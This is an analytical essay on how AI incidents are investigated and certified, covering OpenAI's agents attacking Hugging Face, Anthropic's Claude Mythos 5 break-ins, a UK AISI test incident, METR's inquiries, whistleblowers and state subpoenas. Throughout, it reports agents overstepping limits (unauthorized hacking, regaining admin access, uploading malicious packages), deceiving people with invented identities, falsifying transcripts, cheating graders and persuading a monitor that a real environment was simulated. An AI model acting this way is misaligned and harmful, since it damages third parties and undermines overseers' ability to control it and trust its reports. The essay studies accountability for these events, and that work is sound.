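OpenAI also volunteered in its August report, despite commercial reasons to leave it out, that an unreleased model from the same family as Astra had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stresses that this model had different later-stage training from Astra. The model is separate from the two that the report confirms attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had pointed out to Fortune that the company had named only two models out of a "combination".

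Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the technical report contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's reconstruction included specific lines, and that the report omits the agents' messages OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat conference. OpenAI's companion post does quote many messages and pieces of the agents' reasoning.

The most important omission is the prompt, meaning the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about it. In OpenAI's later experiments, ChatGPT's instructions and software sometimes sharply reduced such attacks, so readers can't judge the cause without seeing the agents' instructions.

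The outside investigation doesn't fill these gaps. According to METR (2026), OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and the review excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's investigation process. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what its staff saw in May and why it took a week after the attack ended to recognise its agents.

OpenAI also says that none of the attempts it observed by agents to falsify their actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to check. Some of the transcripts it gave the outside investigators were partly false, yet its statement could still be right if the transcripts and the logs are separate records.

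### Anthropic revises its explanation

Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed more than OpenAI's did. In July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A partner had built the tests, and a mistake had left them connected to the internet although the instructions said Claude had no internet access. Claude therefore believed, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's words, that the real systems it attacked were simulations.

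Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) still cites operational failure as a cause but adds two forms of misalignment: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also concedes that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. In a later assessment, Anthropic went further, saying it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs on the basis of Claude's own statements.

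An experiment helped change Anthropic's mind. In the worst incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Few outsiders could run this experiment without the company's help, since it requires both the transcript and the model.

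The number of incidents also changed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

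This search was far larger than any outsider could manage, but it relied on Claude to check transcripts of Claude. In the same assessment, Anthropic reports that one type of new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. The first stage of the search looked for things like web addresses, which are harder for a model to explain away. It seems reasonable to trust the search on whether models reached the internet, and somewhat less on how badly they behaved once they did.

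Rivalry may have made the July account too favourable. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed four ways in which its own incidents were different. Two have held up reasonably well: Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records, and its models used an open connection instead of breaking out. The claim about operational failure has not held up, nor has the claim that Anthropic's most recent model stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers reran that transcript, the model kept attacking in most reruns, and Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

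Anthropic had less to lose from its November 2025 report on the Chinese state group that used Claude Code for hacking. Most of the blame fell on the outsiders who had misused the product, and Anthropic's claim that Claude did a large share of the work made Claude look capable. With reports of this kind, readers should worry more about exaggeration than concealment.

### Admissions against interest

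A company's report on itself can still be useful evidence. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person making them, on the theory that people rarely invent things that hurt them. The same reasoning applies to a company's report, provided that readers apply it to individual statements and not to the whole report.

In its report, OpenAI admits that its training rewarded cheating, that on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, and that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. These admissions hurt OpenAI, so they are probably true. OpenAI also says that its commercial safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that the incident was an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. These claims may also be true, but they need outside confirmation because OpenAI would want to make them whether or not they were true.

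An admission is weaker evidence of candour if the speaker had no choice. OpenAI's admission in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face is weak evidence, because Hugging Face was close to finding out. The admission about training is better evidence, because no outsider could have discovered what it revealed. Anthropic's first disclosure also looks fairly candid, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing. But OpenAI had already made such confessions less embarrassing, and further exposure was possible. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

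A company can also admit a smaller fault and miss a larger one. OpenAI first treated its incident as mainly a security problem, and Anthropic first treated its own as mainly operational. Both later decided that misalignment had played a large part. Neither company was necessarily dishonest, because a security failure is quicker to establish than a model's motives. But both first accounts erred in favor of the model, which is the companies' product. Although these are only two cases, they are enough to justify treating a company's early statement that its model was not misaligned as provisional.

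A company has every right to describe its own incidents, but it has no recognised mandate to rule on what they mean for everyone else. OpenAI is writing rules for when staff must escalate signs of misalignment, and already expects them to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. As described, those rules are internal and do not commit the company to telling the public. Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it publishes those criteria, outsiders will at least be able to tell when it has broken them.

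### Employees as a second voice

Employees can see much of the evidence their company sees, and some have different incentives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring tests of the newest models. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees told the Times that no extra safeguards followed. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

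The Times saw the messages, so this does not rest on memory or a grudge. OpenAI attributes its view of the missed signals to "the benefit of hindsight", but the messages show that two people had identified a central weakness beforehand. Some caution is needed, because in a company of OpenAI's size somebody has probably warned about almost everything. Still, the executives' reply is direct evidence that the release schedule influenced decisions about safety testing, which an outsider could otherwise only have suspected.

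Speaking up may have become riskier since. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people around the start of October, two of whom had worked on its Hugging Face investigation. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. He says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", and adds that talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, reports a similar explanation. The third person, Jasmine Wang, says the stated reason was opening an executive's email, and that the company had failed to remove access it had once granted for work.

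OpenAI disputes this. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

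OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right, and the three have their own reputations to defend. Whoever is right, colleagues who don't know which conversations with METR would get them fired have reason to talk to METR less. Outside investigators rely on such conversations to learn what records exist. Anthropic's agreement with METR at least addresses this by permitting employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

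Other employees wait until they have left to criticize the company publicly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, covers the resignation of David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error method guarantees periodic failures, and that these are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson criticizes the company's general approach, so his essay can't settle what happened in July, but he knew how OpenAI puts its official safety documents together.

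California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting certain dangers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

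Unless the employee is reporting a breach of the act itself, the danger must also stem from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Somebody who noticed in May 2026 that a test was badly monitored might have been able to argue that the danger met this standard, but would have been wise to see a lawyer first.

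## Can outside evaluators and academics certify an incident?

Unlike employees, who can open their company's records, outsiders depend on what the company agrees to show them. The best example of what they can do with that access is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work there. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is Redwood's chief scientist and took part under contract to METR.

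### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July. OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides settled on seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour.

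Everything else was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. They could not investigate whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, so they did not vouch for anything in it.

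The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later received about 200 more. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. This was a reasonable way to find transcripts related to the break-in, but a poor way to learn what else the AI had been doing that week.

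On their second visit, in early August, the investigators found a way to estimate how much of the attack was missing from the transcripts. They had a copy of the agents' message board, and complete transcripts would include the agent that wrote each message. Of 100 messages they picked at random, 15 were about the attack. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the attack activity.

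OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some overlapped with the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a particular agent. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to at least an agent could plausibly be as low as 95%, but that is still far above the earlier 30%.

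The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which appeared repeatedly in the messages, was an agent's name. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit. After the first visit, METR had told OpenAI that it was willing to proceed with the data it had, provided it could describe the gaps. Such a report would have been honest but would have missed some of the most important facts.

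The tracing exercise is limited because it compares one set of OpenAI's records with another. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the agents had enough control over its systems to have edited the messages. The investigators think they probably didn't, but can't rule it out. Deliberate concealment by OpenAI also seems unlikely, because to remove an agent from the records convincingly, OpenAI would have had to remove its transcript, its messages and other agents' replies to them.

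### AI agents as investigators

About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research prototype, which the investigators could not run, and more time alone would not have changed that. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it meant that nobody could put the model back in a similar situation to see whether it did the same thing again.

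The other problem was that many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford.

Some of Sol's mistakes were ordinary. It missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent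 to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the board had approved it.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of Sol lying to them, but they say they might have missed one. A model from another company would have had less in common with the agents under investigation, though OpenAI might not have wanted a rival's model reading its transcripts. The investigators also suspected that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so the truth isn't necessarily worse than the report.

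The simplest counts should therefore be the most reliable. The investigators could use a plain text search to find agents that had used the message board, and could check the search against random messages. Findings about what agents were thinking rely much more on Sol's judgement. One sweep of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried. It is safer to conclude that very few tried than that none did, since an unreliable reader is especially likely to miss something that happened only once or twice.

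### What METR had asked for

METR published its proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The table compares that proposal, as The Decoder reported it, with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR asked for | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Outside researchers lead the investigation or review it in depth | They led their own inquiry but could not assess OpenAI's |
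| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
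| Ablation tests, which remove some training data to see what changes | None |
| Study of whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions | Out of scope |
| Study of how training produced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address it | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR's proposal also allowed for narrower first inquiries that would give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was roughly this kind of inquiry, and it did well by that standard, reporting on the agents' reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment within about six weeks of the attack.

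A declaration has to settle four questions. The investigators gave good answers to the first two, whether the event occurred and which AI systems did it. They answered about half of the third. They explained what the agents were trying to do, but there is no independent account of how training made them so persistent.

The terms also excluded much of the evidence on the fourth question, the event's significance, including whether the agents would have gone further if the test had required it and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Cotra later called the incident a major warning shot, but in a personal essay. METR and Redwood therefore established many of the facts needed to declare a warning shot, but neither institution declared one.

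### OpenAI's control over the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. As a safeguard, METR stated at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. The investigators say it had not. The removals they mention include some details of how the prototype was trained and used. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 word-for-word extracts, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

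In a footnote, the investigators explain that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew they might give developers a reason not to invite outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They add that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Few auditors would put this in writing, and it helps readers see which way the investigators were under pressure to lean. An investigator who hopes to be invited back has no reason to make the host look worse, so the alarming findings about OpenAI are unlikely to be exaggerated. Some of the milder passages may understate what the investigators thought in private, but readers can't tell which ones.

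Writing for the newsletter Transformer, Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders and called the three researchers among the most respected in their field. But they objected that three people had only six days, received the fuller data only near the end, and could not study the weeks before and after the chosen dates. They accepted that there might be legitimate reasons for some of these limits, but thought it a "sorry state of affairs" that the company whose model had escaped was the one deciding.

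OpenAI's conduct during the investigation partly answers this concern. It brought the team back twice, switched off safety filters that had hindered the analysis, and raised the team's usage limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. When METR's sampling suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing, OpenAI confirmed the problem with its own larger sample and supplied the data. A company intent on a cover-up could have stopped after the first visit and still claimed it had allowed an independent investigation.

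But OpenAI was free to stop there, so its good behaviour doesn't answer Jackson and Ford's main objection. Cotra, whom they quote, agreed that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering to share data and bring in investigators.

### The inquiry at Anthropic

METR's next investigation had better terms. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should let it look for a wider pattern.

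There is also much less to read, because the four incidents involved only seven runs in total, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign of Claude coordinating with other agents. Human investigators with eight weeks could do much more of the reading themselves.

METR also has specific claims to test, because Anthropic had already published its own assessment. Anthropic concluded that Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done, that the behaviour was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, and that no single root cause in training explained the biased reasoning in the worst incident. The first two claims need outside confirmation because they favour Anthropic. The third may be true, but METR might find something that Anthropic's staff missed.

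Eight weeks from September would normally end in November. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October and November but nothing on the four incidents. This is only weak evidence that METR hasn't finished, because the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, which METR did publish. Without findings, the agreement is evidence of Anthropic's openness but cannot confirm its account of what happened.

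Anthropic has meanwhile gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it said it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic didn't notice its own incidents for months, and it could not have invited anyone to investigate them until it did. An evaluator already inside the company might notice an incident first.

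### More access, less that others can check

Evaluators with inside access to a company may be unable to publish all the evidence behind their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

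That is a believable reason, and METR had the right to tell readers that the redactions had happened. But readers can't check the reasoning, so they have to take much of the assessment on trust, even if trusting METR is an improvement on trusting Anthropic. If Anthropic had a serious incident and METR declared it a warning shot based on evidence nobody else could see, sceptics could fairly object.

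In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a related argument about the whole field, warning that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before anyone knows how to do it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't usually make claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. An accountant can audit a company without publishing all its books because accountants broadly agree on how to audit. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so other researchers need to see the evidence behind their judgements.

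A right to veto a report is worse than a right to redact it, because a redacted report at least shows that something is missing, whereas readers may never learn that a vetoed one existed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes terms under which Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review at all. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. But readers who know that a company can veto reviews should be cautious about a run of favourable ones.

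### METR's past calls

METR has more of a record on such incidents than most outside evaluators. It was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to The Decoder, the report appeared in May and documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. METR described much of the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident about two months before it happened, though on a much smaller scale.

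METR (2026) also grades incidents on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by getting around safeguards or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deceptiveness measures what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Evaluators can use these scales to compare incidents at different companies. A declaring body would also need to specify how high an incident must score on them to count as a warning shot.

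The 44 incidents are all cases in which METR reported a problem. Judging its reliability also requires knowing how often it has wrongly reassured people, and there is little evidence on that yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) at least shows that it will contradict a company in public. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This disagreement is fairly mild, and METR has yet to show what it would do if it believed a company was hiding something serious.

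### What academics can establish without access

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident reporting doesn't provide enough information to understand what went wrong with an AI agent. Structured information, such as the prompts users gave the agent, would help. The July incident supports this argument. Hugging Face had thousands of its own log entries and still couldn't identify whose model had attacked it, so a university team working from published summaries couldn't have identified it either.

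Academics usually can't establish occurrence or attribution by themselves, but they can test explanations of the cause. The agents worked out their universal cheat for ExploitGym partly from the published paper about the test, so other researchers can check without OpenAI's help whether the cheat works. They can also check the estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If impossible tasks drove the agents to misbehave, publicly available models should also cheat more often on impossible tasks than on hard but solvable ones. A university could test this quite cheaply.

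Anthropic has given outsiders more to work with by publishing the transcript of its worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that they were dealing with a real system. Outsiders can now repeat a version of this experiment with other models or with human security experts, which would be a good test of Anthropic's claim that the model had ignored strong evidence.

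Even Anthropic ran into a limit of replication when it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models caused harm only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The experiment can't show whether they recognized the test or were making the same excuse that Mythos 5 had made when it was wrong, and running the test on the real internet to find out would be indefensible.

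A successful replication would therefore show that a model is capable of such behaviour and when it tends to occur. Investigators would still need the original records to establish whether the same thing happened in a particular incident. A failed replication would prove even less if researchers had to use a different model, as they would for most of the July agents.

Peer review has similar limits. Reviewers could have asked for tighter error margins on METR's sampling, or for a second model to check Sol's readings. But peer reviewers rarely examine this much raw data, and the process often takes months, whereas METR and Redwood went from an agreement to a published report in four weeks. Peer review would be more useful for deciding later which early findings still stand than for making a declaration that people need quickly.

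### Funding, friends and opinions

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, in line with its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the incident over six days. That is less than 1% of the funding commitments of about $71 million that METR raised in the six months to August.

METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided model access and tokens for its work. Losing the access would probably hurt METR more than losing the tokens, because an evaluator with plenty of money but no access to new models would have trouble doing its job. Academics who want to study unreleased models are in much the same position, although a tenured professor would still have a salary.

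Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

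The point about authority is correct, but the one about social ties is harder to weigh. Few people can judge an AI agent's transcripts, and many of them know one another, so a strict rule against such ties might leave nobody competent to investigate. METR could reduce the problem by keeping close friends and former partners of a company's staff off that company's case, as auditors do. Published disclosures also help, but readers still have to guess how much a friendship affected a particular judgement.

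Critics who think AI risk is exaggerated may have the opposite worry, that people at METR, which exists to study catastrophic risks, expect AI agents to conspire and so are quick to see a conspiracy. The report on the Hugging Face incident offers some evidence against this, because it includes findings that someone determined to frighten the public would have played down. The investigators wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, that all the falsified transcript entries they found were small tests, and that the agents mainly wanted to fool an automated scorer.

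Even so, a future team would be more convincing if it included a competent sceptic. If a sceptic had read the same transcripts as Cotra and agreed about what the agents did, critics would find it much harder to blame the findings on the investigators' opinions. The sceptic and the other investigators might still disagree about what the incident meant for the future, but the public would know that they agreed on the facts.

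Evaluators can also have their own incidents, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic did its first review of its incidents with Irregular, an outside evaluation partner that was also conducting its own investigation. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. METR did that scan itself, so the result is open to the same doubts as a company's account of its own conduct, although METR has less money at stake.

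Neither METR nor any university has a recognised mandate to declare a warning shot. Governments do treat METR as an authority, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident on 30 September. But METR could not have shown senators the evidence that OpenAI had kept out of the investigation, because METR had never seen it.

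## Can a government body certify an incident?

A government can sometimes order a company to hand over the kind of evidence that METR never saw, but few of the public bodies that specialise in AI safety have that power. They mostly rely on AI companies' permission to test models, and permission to run a test before release doesn't give them access to a company's records after something goes wrong.

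| Body | Can it test models by agreement? | Can it compel evidence after an event? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes, but some companies have held back | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| US state attorneys general | Not part of their work | Yes, mainly documents and written answers |

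### The UK institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AI companies give it access to advanced models under voluntary agreements, Euronext reports. They also let it switch off some of their safety filters so it can measure what the models can do. In late July 2026, this arrangement led to an incident of AISI's own.

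AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks across 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of the machines through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff checked the agent's activity and found it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They stopped every run within an hour.

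AISI then reviewed all the runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

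AISI was in a much better position than METR had been at OpenAI because the agents ran on AISI's own machines, so nobody else chose which transcripts it could see or which dates it could ask about. It published its findings a week after the alert. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, which gives outsiders a second source for at least some of what happened.

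Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, so these figures don't show that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to misbehave. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these and used them, so one badly behaved run may have led to several more.

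The cause is harder to settle, because AISI was investigating its own test. It admits that it left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and was slow to reconsider these choices as models improved. It also misconfigured some instructions, so agents wrongly believed they could not solve the challenge legitimately. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. An outsider should check that claim in particular, because it shifts some of the blame from the institute to the models. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident, but had not yet agreed the scope.

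AISI also calls this precisely the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That gives AISI a little too much credit, because the test was meant to compare two sets of simulated networks, and a general security alert caught the agents three days after the behaviour began.

Even so, the report is useful evidence about the other incidents. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators had suspected the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures were publicity stunts. AISI has no model to sell, and it found agents deceiving people and leaving notes for one another in a test that neither company ran. But the two July incidents shared some causes, including very hard tasks and weakened safeguards, so AISI's findings provide little evidence about how the same models behave in ordinary use.

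AISI concluded that its incident, taken with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape". This is probably the closest a government body came to declaring a warning shot that summer. AISI described the event, named the models, suggested possible causes and explained the implications. But it had no published standard to apply, and it could investigate so thoroughly only because the incident was its own. To investigate an incident inside OpenAI, it would have to ask the company for the records.

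AISI has sometimes published results that companies would dislike. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* cites AISI's earlier finding that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated. Britain also has regulators with legal powers, but they were less visible. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told Reuters it was aware of the hacking incidents and "monitoring developments closely".

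### What Washington can find out

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. It is not a regulator, and it produced none of the main public findings about the Hugging Face incident.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and gave it the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That task could conflict with certifying incidents. If CAISI found that an American company had lost control of its agents, foreign regulators could cite the finding to support stricter rules.

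Federal law didn't fill the gap in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements. The administration was taking a voluntary approach at the time, and Reuters reported in early August that the administration had finalised the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests.

Some federal agencies also want to use the models they might have to judge. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, describes Gold Eagle, a federal initiative on software flaws that brings the National Security Agency and other agencies together with AI developers. A senior White House official said the initiative would use frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find the flaws. Working with the models should teach the agencies a lot about them, but it also gives the agencies a reason to stay on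 good terms with Anthropic.

The White House has since turned to auditors. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six AI companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

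An auditor of this kind who was already inside OpenAI on 5 July, when agents took control of an internal service, might have recognised a near miss. But checking whether a company's controls meet a standard is different from working out why an agent broke into somebody else's servers. A company can also usually replace an auditor it hires. To certify an incident, auditors would need access to transcripts and models, a duty to publish their findings, and protection from being dismissed for them. Unless the final terms include these, an auditor can credibly certify only whether a company's controls worked.

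Police and prosecutors can get search warrants, which no AI institute can. But a criminal case is about whether a person or company committed a crime. Robert Morris released his 1988 worm deliberately, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended a break-in. Prosecutors might therefore reasonably drop the case even if they had no doubt about what the agents did.

State prosecutors are willing to investigate AI companies. Florida's attorney general launched a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The investigation is about whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility, not what its models might do next.

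### Alabama demands the records

The states moved faster than the federal government. In early August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). According to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026), the letter demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hack until it showed it could run them responsibly. On 24 August, Alabama issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence.

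The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), makes 16 requests. They cover all documents about the intrusion, the tests that led to it, and OpenAI's discovery of it, as well as all materials on the unreleased model. They also cover documents on any other incident in which an OpenAI model broke into a computer system.

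METR's terms had excluded much of this. The subpoena covers the period from the warnings in May to the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. OpenAI may still withhold legally privileged documents, which could include CrowdStrike's work because OpenAI hired the firm to assist its outside lawyers. But it has to list each document it withholds, with the author, the date and the legal grounds, so Alabama would at least know which documents it had not seen.

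The subpoena asks for documents but not for use of the models, so investigators couldn't rerun the agents to see what changed their behaviour. A consumer protection office would also struggle to analyse the records, since METR's three specialists had to use AI for most of their reading.

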